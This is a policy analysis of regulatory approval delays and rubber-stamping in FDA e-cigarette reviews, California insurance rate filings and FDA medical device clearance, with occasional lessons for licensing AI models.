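Before the approval, the procedure had become faster and the scientific standard had stayed the same, but the FDA also expected a comprehensive set of safety and effectiveness data with the request. We therefore can't tell from this case how much of the earlier delay came from slow rulemaking and how much came from studies that nobody had done. Companies may have had little reason to pay for those studies, because competitors can eventually use an ingredient once it is in the monograph.

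### E-cigarettes

The FDA's review of e-cigarettes is a much clearer example of overload. Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, the agency must refuse a new tobacco product unless its maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". For an e-cigarette, this means weighing the smokers who might switch to it against the non-smokers, especially teenagers, who might start. The FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes in 2016, when many were already on sale, and let them stay on the market while their makers prepared applications, which were eventually due in September 2020.

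According to GAO's *Tobacco Products*, a September 2026 report from Congress's audit office, the FDA received over 25 million applications for tobacco products in 2020 and 2021, up from just over a thousand in the previous two years. Even at one minute each, they would keep about 200 people busy for a year. The number of applications probably overstates the work, because a single company could apply for dozens of similar flavours.

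By the end of 2025 the FDA had completed all but about 132,000 of these reviews, partly through mass refusals. In 2021 it denied more than a million applications for flavoured e-cigarettes, according to National Law Review's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments (No. 23-1038)* (2025). The agency reasoned that sweet flavours attract teenagers, so makers needed strong evidence that a flavoured product helped more adult smokers to quit or cut down than a tobacco-flavoured one did. The FDA preferred evidence from a randomised trial or a study that followed users over time.

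Drip More, which makes e-cigarette liquids with names like Peachy Rings and Strawberry Bubblegum, asked the FDA to authorise 64 products on 9 September 2020. The FDA refused on 14 October 2021. Judge Huie's opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, describes the review (*Drip More LLC v. FDA*, 2026). The FDA's reviewers stopped when they saw that the applications lacked a comparison with tobacco-flavoured products, and did not assess the other parts.

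In *NicQuid v. FDA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, discusses an internal FDA memo from 2021 and a tick-box form for reviewers that followed it. The form recorded only whether an application contained a randomised trial or a long-term study. The FDA later rescinded the memo, and it maintains that it assessed NicQuid's application individually.

Shallow review can evidently lead to refusals as easily as approvals. Unlike a patent applicant, a tobacco company has to prove its case, so an overloaded reviewer can refuse the application at the first missing study.

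The manufacturers objected that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied. Its earlier guidance had suggested that they would probably not need new long-term studies. The Fifth Circuit sided with them in 2024, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision on 2 April 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, the Fifth Circuit was wrong to set aside the refusals as "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an unreasonable agency decision. The Fifth Circuit had also used the wrong test to decide whether the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans was harmless, and the justices sent the case back.

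The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FDA should have adopted the comparison as a formal rule, which would have required it to publish a draft and invite comments. Lower courts have since disagreed on that question. FDA Law Blog reports that in June 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel called the requirement "a balancing test, not a ban", but the panel considered only the Tobacco Control Act. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit ruled against Drip More and held that the FDA needed no formal rule. Nine days later, in NicQuid's case, the Fifth Circuit held that the general law on agency procedure did require one, and that the FDA's standard "amounts to a de facto ban". The court cancelled the refusals and told the FDA to reconsider the requirement or adopt it as a formal rule. Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) predicts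 that the agency will appeal.

The Fifth Circuit relied partly on the approval rate. By the manufacturers' count, the FDA had refused more than 1.2 million flavoured e-cigarettes. It had authorised only 45 e-cigarettes of any kind, out of more than six million submitted. But a low approval rate is weak evidence of a ban, because it also depends on what companies submit. The FDA told GAO that poor applications had slowed its reviews, and the Fifth Circuit itself observed that makers of the few approved flavoured products had supplied the comparison. In May 2026 the FDA also authorised four products from Glas, in menthol, mango and blueberry flavours.

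Companies that applied in 2020 have a stronger case that they faced a ban, because many learned of the decisive requirement only when the FDA refused their applications. Later applicants could read those refusals and knew what the agency wanted. For them, the requirement looks more like a strict standard, and perhaps one that small makers of liquids could not afford to meet.

The law against unapproved sales was also enforced unevenly, so long waits fell hardest on the companies that obeyed it. Subsidiaries of the tobacco companies Altria and R.J. Reynolds are challenging the FDA's review rule, complaining that reviews run well past the statutory deadline while illegal Chinese products flood the market (Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*). Paediatricians, parents and health groups have sued the FDA over an enforcement policy that, they say, lets e-cigarettes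 onto the market without the required review (Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*).

R Street Institute's *The Public Health Cost of FDA's Tobacco Review Delays* (2026) argues that avoidable delays cause deaths by prolonging smoking. This is true only to the extent that smokers would have switched to the delayed products, and the FDA has been asking manufacturers of flavoured products to show something close to that.

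The courts were slow to decide both companies' cases. Drip More petitioned in November 2021 and lost almost five years later. NicQuid won more than two years after it was refused approval, but the ruling only entitled it to another decision. The Fifth Circuit suspended the refusal in the meantime, which can help a company whose product is already on sale. A suspension would do little for the developer of a new AI model, who would still have no approval.

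On 28 September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced it would consider replacing its review framework for new tobacco products. It cited its own experience, the illicit market and the pace of new products, and said reviews would continue in the meantime.

### Shortage, unwillingness or missing evidence

Applicants often can't tell why they are waiting for approval, but the regulator may be able to find the reason in its records. If the cause is a shortage of reviewers, some files sit unopened while staff finish others at a steady rate. In that case, more reviewers, fewer applications or a simpler examination would shorten the wait. To detect a shortage, the agency has to record when someone is working on a file, when it is in line and when the applicant has it. The FDA's tobacco centre could not fully do this. GAO found that the centre's data system did not track the steps of the scientific review,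 and recommended that the centre collect the missing data.

Unwillingness to approve shows up later, when reviewers have finished and nobody will sign the approval. Henry Miller's insulin review at the FDA is a small example. The EU moratorium was a large one, and extra reviewers there would only have produced more finished files for governments to block. Applicants in these cases need someone with the power to force a reasoned decision. If politicians want a halt, they can enact it openly and say what would end it.

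When an application lacks evidence, the regulator can name the studies it wants, and applicants who supply them get a decision on the merits. The remedy is to publish the requirement before companies apply, and perhaps to share the cost of studies that would benefit a whole industry. But for some of the most serious risks from AI, a regulator has no agreed test to publish. Until researchers develop one, the government has to choose between allowing limited release and openly making developers wait.

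One cause can also look like another. An unwilling agency can keep asking for data, and an overloaded one can refuse files over a single omission. Applications that contain everything the regulator has asked for are the most informative. If they wait unopened, the agency probably lacks staff. If reviewers examine them and then ask for something new each time, the cause is more likely an unsettled standard or a reluctance to approve.

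The reason for a delay could have legal consequences for AI. OpenAI's proposal excuses developers from waiting when CAISI lacks capacity, so someone would have to establish why a review missed its deadline, and both the developer and the agency would have a stake in the answer.

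## Insurance rate filing in California

California's insurance regulator has missed its review deadlines for decades, and the regulator, insurers and consumer groups disagree about who is to blame. In 1988, voters passed Proposition 103, which requires insurers to get the regulator's approval for car, home and business insurance prices before charging them, and sets deadlines for the regulator's reviews. In *Revisions to Department Review of Complete Rate Applications*, Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara (2024) acknowledged that reviews had run past those deadlines ever since.

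### Why states review insurance prices

An insurer takes money now and promises to pay claims later. If its prices are too low, it may be unable to pay, and if they are too high, customers overpay for something they often have to buy before they can drive or get a mortgage. California therefore forbids rates that are "excessive", "inadequate" or "unfairly discriminatory", and most other states have a similar standard.

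States differ in when they review insurance rates. Some, like California, require approval before an insurer can charge a new rate. In file-and-use states, the insurer may charge the rate as soon as it files it, and the regulator can object afterwards. A slow review then does the insurer little harm, but customers may pay an unjustified price in the meantime. Illinois has had no insurance rating law since 1971, according to *Rethinking Prop 103's Approach to Insurance Regulation*, a paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) that sets out much of the industry's case against California's system.

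Before 1988, California insurers only had to send their rate manuals to the state. Car insurance premiums rose from $4.3 billion in 1984 to $7.3 billion in 1987, and 51.1% of voters backed Proposition 103 in 1988. The measure ordered a 20% cut in rates, required approval for later increases and decreases, and made the commissioner an elected official.

Whether the law has lowered prices is disputed. Its supporters say it saved drivers as much as $154 billion between 1989 and 2015. ICLE says that figure depends on projecting each year's premiums from the last. ICLE instead compares premiums with claims, and calculates that Californians would have paid nearly $25 billion less without the law. That method assumes the law did not affect claims.

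### A filing, step by step

An insurer applies electronically, following the California Department of Insurance's 71-page *Prior Approval Rate Application Filing Instructions* (2026). The department has 30 days to check that the application is complete. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Receipt of Rate Application By Commissioner*, an application counts as received only when every required document has arrived, so the review period doesn't start while any are missing.

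The department then publishes a notice. Members of the public have 45 days to challenge the application by asking for a hearing. If nobody does and the commissioner doesn't order one, the rate counts as approved 60 days after the notice. Otherwise, it counts as approved 180 days after the application is received, unless the commissioner has rejected it after a hearing or there are "extraordinary circumstances".

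Challengers who join the review are called intervenors. The insurer must pay an intervenor's reasonable fees if the intervenor represents consumers and makes a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The most active is Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote Proposition 103. It received 87% of the $12.2 million that intervenors earned between 2013 and 2023, according to the ICLE brief *The Questionable Value of California's Rate Intervenors* (Lehmann and Adams, 2024).

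The department and any intervenor usually send the insurer several rounds of questions. All three then meet to compare their calculations, and in most cases they settle on a rate. If they can't agree, an intervenor can require the commissioner to hold a hearing on any home or car insurance increase above 7%. Many insurers request 6.9% to stay below that limit, even when their own figures would support a much larger increase.

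At a hearing, an administrative law judge employed by the department takes evidence and proposes a decision, which the commissioner can accept, reject or change. Insurers have reason to avoid hearings. State Farm General asked for a 6.4% rate increase in 2015, and after a hearing the commissioner ordered it to cut its rates and pay refunds. The company got the order overturned in court, but that took years. As of January 2024, no rate hearing had been completed since 2016.

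The department's judges have recently complained about the process too. *Lawsuit By Former Chief Administrative Law Judge Alleges Illegal Interference in Decisions*, by Consumer Watchdog's president, Jamie Court (2026), reports that Kristin Rosi, the former chief judge, sued in September 2026. *CA Insurance Department accidentally reveals another judge complained about internal misconduct* (Sumagaysay, 2026) reports that the department's response revealed that a serving judge had also complained of wrongdoing. These are allegations, but they concern the only step meant to give an insurer or intervenor a neutral decision.

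### How the 60-day limit lost its force

The department avoids the deadline by asking insurers to waive it, which ICLE says is routine. If an insurer refuses, the department must approve the rate or call a hearing before the deadline. ICLE says the department always calls a hearing because it can't finish a review in time. ICLE estimates that an insurer that signs the waiver can hope for approval in about six months, while one that refuses should expect to wait at least a year.

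Wawanesa General, a car insurer, waived the deadline on an application filed in December 2021, then changed its mind and chose the hearing route. Approval came in March 2023, 15 months after the filing. For most of that time the commissioner was approving almost no increases in car insurance rates, so the case may exaggerate the delay that refusing a waiver usually causes.

Deemed approval is meant to put pressure on the regulator, but in California an insurer can invoke it only by risking a slower procedure. Insurers must also bring their next application to the same department, which gives them another reason to sign a waiver of deemed approval. The text of Proposition 103 still suggests that an ordinary application should take no more than six months.

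### How long reviews take

California took an average of 236 days to review home insurance filings and 226 days to review car insurance filings, according to five-year averages in an ICLE paper whose state comparisons mostly cover 2018 to 2022. Only Colorado was slower. California's average review time for home insurance filings also rose, from 157 days in 2013 to 2019 to 293 days in 2020 to 2022.

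The actuarial firm Milliman has published more recent figures on the average number of days from filing to approval, grouped by year of approval.

| Year of approval | California, home | All states, home | California, car | All states, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 | 51 | 219 | 49 |
| 2020 | 271 | 60 | 231 | 48 |
| 2021 | 319 | 72 | 197 | 71 |
| 2022 | 371 | 63 | 206 | 57 |
| 2023 | 353 | 65 | 245 | 64 |
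| 2024 | 299 | 78 | 269 | 69 |
| 2025, first half | 268 | 73 | 185 | 59 |

Comparisons with other states need some care because Milliman calculates average filing times the same way whether or not insurers have to wait for approval before using a rate. In Texas, a file-and-use state, home insurance filings took an average of 205 days in the year to June 2025, but insurers could generally charge the new rates during the review. In California, insurers had to keep charging their old rates while they waited.

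The figures also leave out applications that are still waiting. Consumer Watchdog counted only one approved increase in California car insurance rates between January 2021 and early November 2022, yet the average decision time for car insurance filings was lower in those years than in 2020. It rose in 2023 and 2024, when the department was approving far more increases. A regulator that stops deciding its hardest cases can therefore look faster at first, then slower when it starts to clear them.

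### Too few staff, or something else?

Insurers submitted more than 25,000 applications between January 2019 and December 2023, or about 5,000 a year, according to Consumer Watchdog. The total includes rates, policy rules and other filings. Consumer Watchdog, ICLE and Lara's bulletin all omit the number of people who review these applications, although it is central to the argument among them.

There are still some signs of a shortage. Lara's bulletin lists, among the causes of delay, complex applications that take a lot of staff time, and in 2023 he promised to hire more reviewers. Proposition 103 lets the commissioner hire the staff the law requires and charge the cost to insurers, so money should not have been the obstacle.

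ICLE's data show that companies in California file unusually few rate changes, but this doesn't rule out reviewer overload. ICLE reasons that slow reviews discourage insurers from filing, so the delay could explain the small number. Each filing may also take more work to review than in other states. ICLE says that California is the only prior-approval state that lets its commissioner insist on the "most actuarially sound" rate.

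Lara has put much of the blame on insurers. In December 2023 he told state legislators that, according to his analysts, the department was waiting for information from the company 80% of the time. Consumer Watchdog, which reports this testimony, reviewed 35 of its own challenges and found at least eight in which the insurer did nothing for more than two months. That share is well below 80%, though it leaves out insurers that replied promptly with incomplete information. Allstate stopped communicating for six months after Consumer Watchdog asked about neighbourhoods where the insurer had quietly stopped selling policies.

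The department is partly responsible for incomplete applications. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Insurance Commissioner Lara moves forward with the first steps in his plan* explains that the old regulations did not specify exactly what a complete application had to contain.

Insurers and ICLE blame intervenors for delays. Lehmann and Adams cite the averages of 236 and 226 days as evidence that intervention is slow, but those averages cover all filings, and most filings have no intervenor. Consumer Watchdog completed only 42 challenges while insurers submitted those 25,000 applications, though this comparison understates its role because most applications are not requests for higher home or car rates. The department approved 179 home and car rate increases between December 2022 and December 2023, and Consumer Watchdog settled 19 challenges to such increases during 2023, so it was involved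 in roughly one in ten, including requests from some of the state's largest insurers.

Challenged applications take a long time. For 24 that reached a joint meeting, the department took an average of 7.2 months to start arranging the meeting, which took place about a month later, and a settlement took another 3.7 months. The first period includes time spent waiting for the insurer's answers, so it doesn't show how long the application sat untouched. But the rules for intervenors had not changed since 2006, so they can't by themselves explain why home insurance reviews took more than twice as long in 2022 as in 2019.

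Reluctance to approve increases best explains the halt in car insurance rate approvals. Accidents fell sharply when the pandemic began, and in April 2020 Consumer Watchdog urged Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara to stop all increases. As driving recovered and repair costs rose, more than three-quarters of the state's car insurers applied for rate increases. Approvals resumed within weeks of Lara's re-election in November 2022, which a shortage of reviewers would not normally explain.

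The department then went from delaying applications to reviewing them less thoroughly. In June 2022, GEICO had asked to raise its car insurance rates by 6.9%. Consumer Watchdog was still waiting for data when Lara approved the increase on 6 December, two days before a scheduled meeting. The head of the department's rate branch later told GEICO's lawyer that the review had been "limited in scope in order to achieve approvals more quickly", and that the company's next application would get a more standard review. In that application GEICO asked for 20.8%, and the department approved 12.8%.

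The evidence for home insurance is less clear. Wildfire losses led insurers to request larger rate increases, which need more analysis and are more likely to trigger a compulsory hearing. That would lengthen reviews even if the department's staffing and attitude to insurers had not changed. A record of who was holding each file, like the one GAO wanted from the FDA's tobacco centre, would settle much of the argument over why reviews take so long.

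### What intervenors add

Consumer Watchdog defends its role partly by quoting an earlier commissioner, John Garamendi, who admitted that the department couldn't pursue every allegation of misconduct by insurers. It also argues that, because there is no single correct rate, someone should check the insurer's judgement from the customer's side. In one application, it found a rule that let Pacific Specialty refuse to insure homes in neighbourhoods "not showing pride of ownership", and it got the rule removed.

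Consumer Watchdog says that its challenges saved Californians $5.51 billion between 2002 and 2023, for $11.6 million in fees. Of 33 challenges to rate changes since 2019, 19 ended with the department approving a smaller increase, seven with the insurer withdrawing, and seven with the department approving the full request. For home insurance in 2022 and 2023, insurers received an average of 97% of the increase they asked for when the group stayed out and 62% when it took part.

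These figures probably overstate what the group achieved. The group counts the whole difference between the requested and approved rates as its saving, although the department's actuaries might have cut some of the requests anyway. It also chooses which applications to challenge, and presumably picks those that look inflated. Lehmann and Adams add that the department's judges have sometimes dismissed the group's actuarial work, in one case as "deficient and not credible".

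ICLE reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing approved increases with those that the insurers' own analyses supported. It finds that home insurance approvals fell short by an average of 29 percentage points. Suppose an insurer's analysis supports a 36% increase, but the insurer requests 6.9% to avoid a compulsory hearing, and the regulator approves that request. Consumer Watchdog would record that the insurer received everything it asked for, while ICLE would record a shortfall of about 29 points. Both sets of figures could be right if insurers cut their requests before filing, which they may do because they fear a long review or are competing for customers.

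Intervenors give the state extra reviewers at the applicant's expense, which could appeal to an AI regulator with few staff. In California they work from public documents, but outside reviewers of an AI model would need access to the model.

### Did slow approval drive insurers away?

By September 2023, insurers with 63% of California's home insurance market had announced they would stop or limit sales of new policies. State Farm General, the largest, had stopped in May. ICLE attributes these withdrawals to the state keeping prices too low.

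Insurers can keep selling at their old rates, so the system as a whole is not a full de facto ban, but this helps them little if the old rates no longer cover claims. The halt on car insurance increases came closer to a ban, because almost no insurer could get an increase for nearly two years. Companies responded by advertising less and asking customers to pay more upfront. They had a legal right to any increase they could prove necessary, but according to Consumer Watchdog, none sued over the halt.

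The department approved 61 home insurance rate increases, averaging 13.4%, between December 2022 and December 2023, the same year that many home insurers pulled back. Insurers mainly complained about what they could include in a price. They had to base expected wildfire losses on their average over the past 20 years, and could not use computer models of future fires or count the cost of reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. A faster reviewer applying the same rules would have approved the same inadequate prices sooner.

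Insurers' other costs were rising too. The wildfires of 2017 and 2018 left home insurers with underwriting losses of $20 billion, twice their combined underwriting profit from 1991 to 2016. Reinsurance prices for North American property more than doubled between 2017 and 2023. In December 2019 the state also began barring insurers from dropping customers near major fires. The ban at first covered about 800,000 policies, and it may have made insurers warier of taking on new customers.

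Experience in other states supports ICLE's view that strict price regulation drives insurers away. The number of companies selling car insurance in New Jersey rose from 17 to 39 after the state relaxed its rules in 2003, and the number in South Carolina doubled after a similar change in 1999. But ICLE doesn't separate the effect of quicker approval from that of higher permitted prices.

California has since changed its pricing rules through regulations completed in December 2024, which let insurers use wildfire models and include some reinsurance costs in their rates if they commit to covering more homes in high-risk areas. The California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara Announces Major Reforms to the Intervenor Process* (2025) names five insurers, including Allstate and Farmers, that had announced plans to expand or resume sales. In *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million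 in Rate Hikes*, Balber (2026) counted only about 12,000 new home policies, while ten insurers had sought $571 million in rate increases. Balber writes for Consumer Watchdog, which opposes the new rules, and the count leaves out existing policies that insurers would otherwise have dropped. Still, such a small number suggests that price limits were not the only thing keeping insurers away.

### Attempts to speed up reviews

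Lara's bulletin of August 2024 set out a new timetable, under which the department would review a complete application within 60 days of the public notice. It could give itself two 30-day extensions if it explained in writing what remained unresolved. After 120 days it would name a rate it considered lawful, and the insurer would have ten days to accept or reject it. If an intervenor sought a hearing on a larger increase, the intervenor would also have to agree to the rate. If the insurer rejected the rate, the 30-day extensions would continue. Insurers would get a useful answer at four months, but not automatic approval. The timetable would begin only after the department finished a software tool for checking insurers' data.

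Milliman's averages for review time fell between 2024 and the first half of 2025, by about a tenth for home insurance and almost a third for car insurance. But home insurance reviews had been getting shorter since 2022, before the bulletin, and the car insurance average probably fell partly because the department had cleared old applications. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the timetable worked.

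Lara also tried to change the rules for intervenors. According to *The California Department of Insurance Submits Its Final Proposal* (Baysinger, Duchene and colleagues, 2026), the version he sent for legal approval in April 2026 would have refused payment for work that duplicated the department's own and given judges 30 days to rule on a proposed settlement. Consumer Watchdog (2026) announced in early June that Lara had withdrawn the proposal, so it never affected review times.

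In October 2026 the department introduced an optional review that takes place before an insurer formally applies. Insurance Journal's *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications* (2026) reports that the department can publish its first estimate of a suitable rate, and the insurer can accept it or supply more evidence. Insurance Journal says that the regulation keeps the intervenor process, but Consumer Watchdog's *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates* (2026) argues that it shuts the public out. The review could also lower the average time from filing to approval without shortening insurers' total wait, if the department does much of its work before the formal filing.

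Jane Kim, elected in November 2026 to replace Lara, plans to review his reforms (Jergler, 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*). Kim has also proposed a compulsory public programme to insure existing homes against wildfire, which would remove much of the most disputed risk from private insurers' rate filings. The programme would need the support of the legislature and the governor.

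## Medical device clearance, where backlogs and rubber-stamping met

An approval looks the same whether reviewers studied the application for a month or signed it without reading it. A California official told GEICO's lawyer that the company's review had been limited, but outsiders rarely get such an admission. The FDA's review of medical devices offers better evidence than most approval regimes do. The agency receives about 4,000 applications a year through its busiest route, clears most of them, and publishes detailed counts of what happened to the rest.

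### How to test for rubber-stamping

Three measures help to show whether a regulator's examination could really detect faults or is only a rubber stamp:

1. How often the review changes an outcome.
2. How much evidence the regulator demands, and on what question.
3. How many faults surface later that a proper review would have caught.

A review changes an outcome when the regulator refuses a product, or when the applicant withdraws or alters it to get approval. The approval rate reflects only the refusals. Suppose 100 companies each want to sell a product, and the regulator is known to be strict. Thirty never apply, ten withdraw when reviewers ask hard questions, and the regulator approves 57 of the remaining 60. Its approval rate is 95%, although 43 of the 100 products never reach the market. A regulator that reads nothing and refuses one file in 20 for a missing signature would also have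 an approval rate of 95%.

A low approval rate doesn't prove that review was careful either, as the FDA's mass refusals of e-cigarettes suggest. It is more informative to compare similar applications that received different amounts of scrutiny, as Frakes and Wasserman did with patents.

The amount of evidence matters less than what it shows. A company can submit a thousand pages showing that a new device resembles an old one without showing that either works. Counts of later faults also have to be interpreted carefully, because a factory error years after approval is little evidence of how good the review was. A fair comparison of approval routes also has to account for how many products each route let through and how much harm those products could do if they failed.

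### Three routes to market

Congress gave the FDA its main powers over medical devices in 1976. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, explains that the law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as bedpans, which must meet general rules on matters like manufacturing. Class II devices are medium-risk and may also have to meet "special controls" written for their category. Class III devices are the highest-risk and normally need clinical testing before sale. The manufacturer proposes a category, based mainly on what the device is for, and the FDA can dispute it.

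Most class II devices use a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technological characteristics, or, if these differ, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions about safety or effectiveness.

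The De Novo route is for a new kind of device that has no predicate but whose risks can be managed with general or special controls. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, competitors can use that device as a predicate for their own 510(k) applications. Premarket approval (PMA) is for high-risk devices. The applicant must show that its own device is safe and effective, usually with clinical data.

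Emergo by UL, a consultancy, summarises how many devices the FDA authorised by each route in 2025. The time goals come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* and count only the days when the FDA has the file.

| Route | What the applicant must show | Goal for 2025 | Authorised in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is equivalent to one already on sale | 95% within 90 days | 3,238 |
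| De Novo | Controls can manage the risks of a new kind of device | 70% within 150 days | 27 |
| PMA | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence | 90% within 180 days, or 320 with an advisory committee | 41 |

About 98% of these devices came through 510(k). (The table leaves out 2,210 approved changes to devices that already had premarket approval.)

The 510(k) route saves labour because the reviewer can rely on an earlier decision and concentrate on the differences. Kim cites an average review time of 20 hours, which the Supreme Court contrasted in 1996 with 1,200 hours for a premarket approval. Both figures are decades old, and a 510(k) review probably takes longer today, but they give a rough idea of the difference in workload. The FDA received 4,151 510(k) applications in the fiscal year ending 30 September 2025. At 20 hours each, they would occupy about 46 full-time reviewers,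 and at 1,200 hours each, about 2,800. The second number overstates the staff the FDA would need, because many companies would never apply if they had to run a clinical trial first. Even so, relying on earlier decisions saves more reviewer time than any plausible hiring drive could add.

### From a waiting period to a negotiated clock

Under the original 510(k) rule, a manufacturer had to notify the FDA 90 days before it began selling a device, and could start selling if the agency had not objected by then. A device could therefore go on sale unexamined if nobody had time to read its file. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 made manufacturers wait for an FDA order, so an unread file now kept the device off the market. A backlog of overdue applications built up in the early 1990s.

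In 2002 Congress let the FDA charge device companies fees to help pay for reviews. According to ASPE's *FDA User Fees* (2023), a brief from the US health department's policy office, the aim was to make reviews more predictable and get products to market faster. Fees supplied $228 million, or 35%, of the FDA's device budget in fiscal 2022. A company seeking premarket approval paid $441,547 in fiscal 2023, unless it qualified for the lower small-business rate.

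The FDA and the industry renegotiate fees and review goals every five years. Trunzo (2025), speaking for the trade association AdvaMed, recalls that the goals in the first agreement were too complex. The third agreement added a goal for total time to a decision, including the time applicants take to answer questions. Trunzo also says fees are not, and should not be, "a guarantee of approval".

The FDA decided 99% of the 510(k) applications it received in fiscal 2024 within 90 days of its own time, above its goal of 95%. But average total time was 139 days, against a goal of 124. For fiscal 2023, average total time was 127 days, one day under the goal. Premarket approvals that year took 302 days on average, against a goal of 290.

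The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives higher average total review times for 510(k) files, partly because it calculates them differently and covers a slightly different set. The averages were 141 days for fiscal 2023, 144 for 2024 and 141 for 2025. The goal for 2025 was 112 days, which the FDA and the industry will almost certainly miss. Of the 144 days in 2024, the FDA had the file for about 75 and the applicant for about 69, so more reviewers could shorten only part of the wait.

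Reviewers seem to pace their work by the 90-day deadline. About two-fifths of the 510(k) decisions for fiscal 2024 came between the 85th and 90th day of FDA time. Those files may have sat unread for weeks or had steady attention throughout. The FDA's figures don't separate reading time from waiting time, so they can't show how much scrutiny a file received.

The investment firm BTIG calculated that the average 510(k) clearance took about 156 days in the first half of 2026, about a week longer than in 2025, and that the average premarket approval took 599 days, up from 402 (MedTech Dive, 2026). The premarket average covers only 23 approvals, and a few very slow ones account for much of the rise. Former officials told MedTech Dive that the FDA's staff losses since 2025 had left the remaining reviewers with large workloads.

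Reviewers also spend time on companies that have not yet applied. Before applying, a company can file a pre-submission to ask the FDA what evidence it will want. The FDA received about 1,820 of these in fiscal 2013 and 4,502 in fiscal 2025. The agreement for 2018 to 2022 provided money for roughly 2,350 a year, and requests exceeded that by as many as 1,000. Good advice can prevent a weak application and avoid a second review. But if an agency budgets only for applications, its experts will have less time than planned.

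The current agreement expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA will need a new law to keep collecting fees. An FDA notice in the Federal Register (2026) sets out a draft agreement for fiscal 2028 to 2032. The 510(k) goal for total time would start at 128 days and fall to 112 by 2032. Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V* (2026) points out that the current agreement was supposed to reach 112 days in 2025. The goal for premarket approvals would stay at 285 days. De Novo applicants would get a firmer commitment, with 90% of decisions due within 150 days of FDA time.

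The draft is also meant to manage demand for advice. Companies would pay a fee for an initial pre-submission and get a credit towards the fee for a later application. For narrow follow-up questions, the FDA would reply within 45 days instead of the usual 70. Unlike the current agreement, the draft sets no hiring targets, although the FDA would have to report its device staff numbers twice a year. The FDA would also keep at least eight weeks of operating costs in reserve and could raise registration fees if the reserve ran low (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MDUFA VI*).

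By March 2029 the FDA would also publish a plan for forecasting how many reviewers it needs and where. It has charged device companies fees since 2002, so a new AI regulator should not assume that collecting fees will give it good workload data.

### How often device review changes the outcome

The FDA's headline approval rate of about 95% for 510(k) applications counts only those it cleared or refused. In fiscal 2024 the FDA received 3,554 applications, not counting those that went to outside reviewers, and accepted 3,462 of them for full review. By the end of June 2026 it had cleared 2,886 and refused 141. Applicants had withdrawn another 230, and the FDA had deleted 195, which it generally does when an applicant stops responding. Nearly one in five of the applications it received therefore failed to produce a clearance.

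Some of those companies may have withdrawn for business reasons or tried again later with a better application. Others presumably withdrew because they expected a refusal. The review therefore changed the outcome for between 4% of applications, the share that the FDA refused, and 19%, the share that did not succeed. This range does not count devices that companies altered to win clearance.

Reviewers also send many applications back with questions. The 510(k) applications that reached a decision went through an average of 1.69 review cycles, so about four in ten cycles ended without a decision. An agency that approved everything would have little reason to ask so many questions. But these figures don't show whether the questions led companies to retest a battery that could overheat or only to correct a form.

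Before full review, the FDA checks that an application is complete. It turned away 21% of 510(k) applications at this stage in fiscal 2023 and 5% in 2024. An interactive form that guides applicants through the required contents may explain part of the drop. Most of the rejected applications passed on a later attempt, so counting them as refusals would make the review look stricter than it was.

Refusal rates also differ between the FDA's specialist offices. For applications received in fiscal 2025, the office for heart devices refused 13% of those it decided, compared with 4% across all offices. Reviewers may be stricter with heart devices, or the applications may be weaker or more novel.

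### What an equivalence review can miss

Clearance depends heavily on the quality of the earlier decision. A device cleared through 510(k) can itself serve as a predicate, so companies can build long chains of devices, each similar to the one before. Small changes that each seemed harmless can add up, and the latest device may work quite differently from the original, which Kim compares to a game of telephone.

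A manufacturer can also cite several predicates at once. The DePuy ASR XL hip replacement had six, and even combined they did not cover everything the new hip did. Each part might have had a good record, but the comparison could not show how the parts would behave together. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after many patients had needed repeat surgery.

The 510(k) route has no general requirement for a clinical trial, and reviewers must justify asking for more. Kim overstates this by saying that 510(k) involves "no requirements for testing". The law lets the FDA ask for clinical or scientific data, but only when it needs the data to decide on equivalence, and it must consider the least burdensome way for the company to supply them. A special control may also require tests for a whole category of devices.

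In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government, concluded that 510(k) could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness. Many of the original predicates had gone on sale before 1976, and nobody had systematically assessed their safety or effectiveness. The institute did not claim that devices already on the market were unsafe, but it recommended that the FDA stop adjusting the process and spend its limited resources on designing a replacement.

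GAO had raised a narrower objection in 2009. The FDA was still using 510(k), the lighter route, for some class III devices, even though it had itself judged them to carry the highest risk. Congress had meant this as a temporary arrangement for types of device that were on sale before the 1976 law. GAO wanted the agency either to require full premarket approval for these devices or to move them to a lower class.

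Recalls can show whether weak review lets faults through, but the raw numbers are misleading. Critics point out that most devices in the most serious recalls came through 510(k), but in 2025 the FDA cleared 79 devices through 510(k) for every one it approved through a PMA. If both groups failed equally often, almost 99% of recalls would involve 510(k) devices. These devices could therefore account for most recalls and still fail less often than PMA devices. Even a lower failure rate would not prove that the review works, because 510(k) devices are generally less dangerous to begin with.

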